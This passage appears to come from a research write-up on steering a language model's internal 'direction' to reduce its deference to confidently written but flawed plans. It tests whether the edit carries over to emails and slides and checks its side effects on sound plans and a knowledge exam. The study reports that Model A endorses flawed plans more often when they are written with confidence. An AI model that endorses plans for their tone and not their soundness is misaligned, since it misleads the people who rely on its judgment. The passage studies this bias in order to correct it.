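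**Transfer to new formats.** The researchers next keep the direction fixed and present the plans as emails and as slides. In emails, Model A endorses 21% of the modest plans and 35% of the confident ones, and setting the projection back lowers the second figure to 23%. In slides, it endorses 21% and 36%, and the same edit lowers the second figure only to 34%. The model defers to confident writers in both formats, but the direction explains most of this bias in emails and little of it in slides. A developer who relied on the edit would therefore leave the bias in slides almost unchanged. The misalignment directions similarly failed to carry over from advice to code.

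The researchers measure the edit's side effects because it might simply make Model A harsher about every plan. They test the edited model on sound plans written in confident language, where endorsements fall from 81% to 79%, and on a general knowledge exam, where the score changes by less than a point. If endorsements of sound plans had fallen to 60%, the drop from 37% to 24% on flawed plans would be weak evidence about deference.
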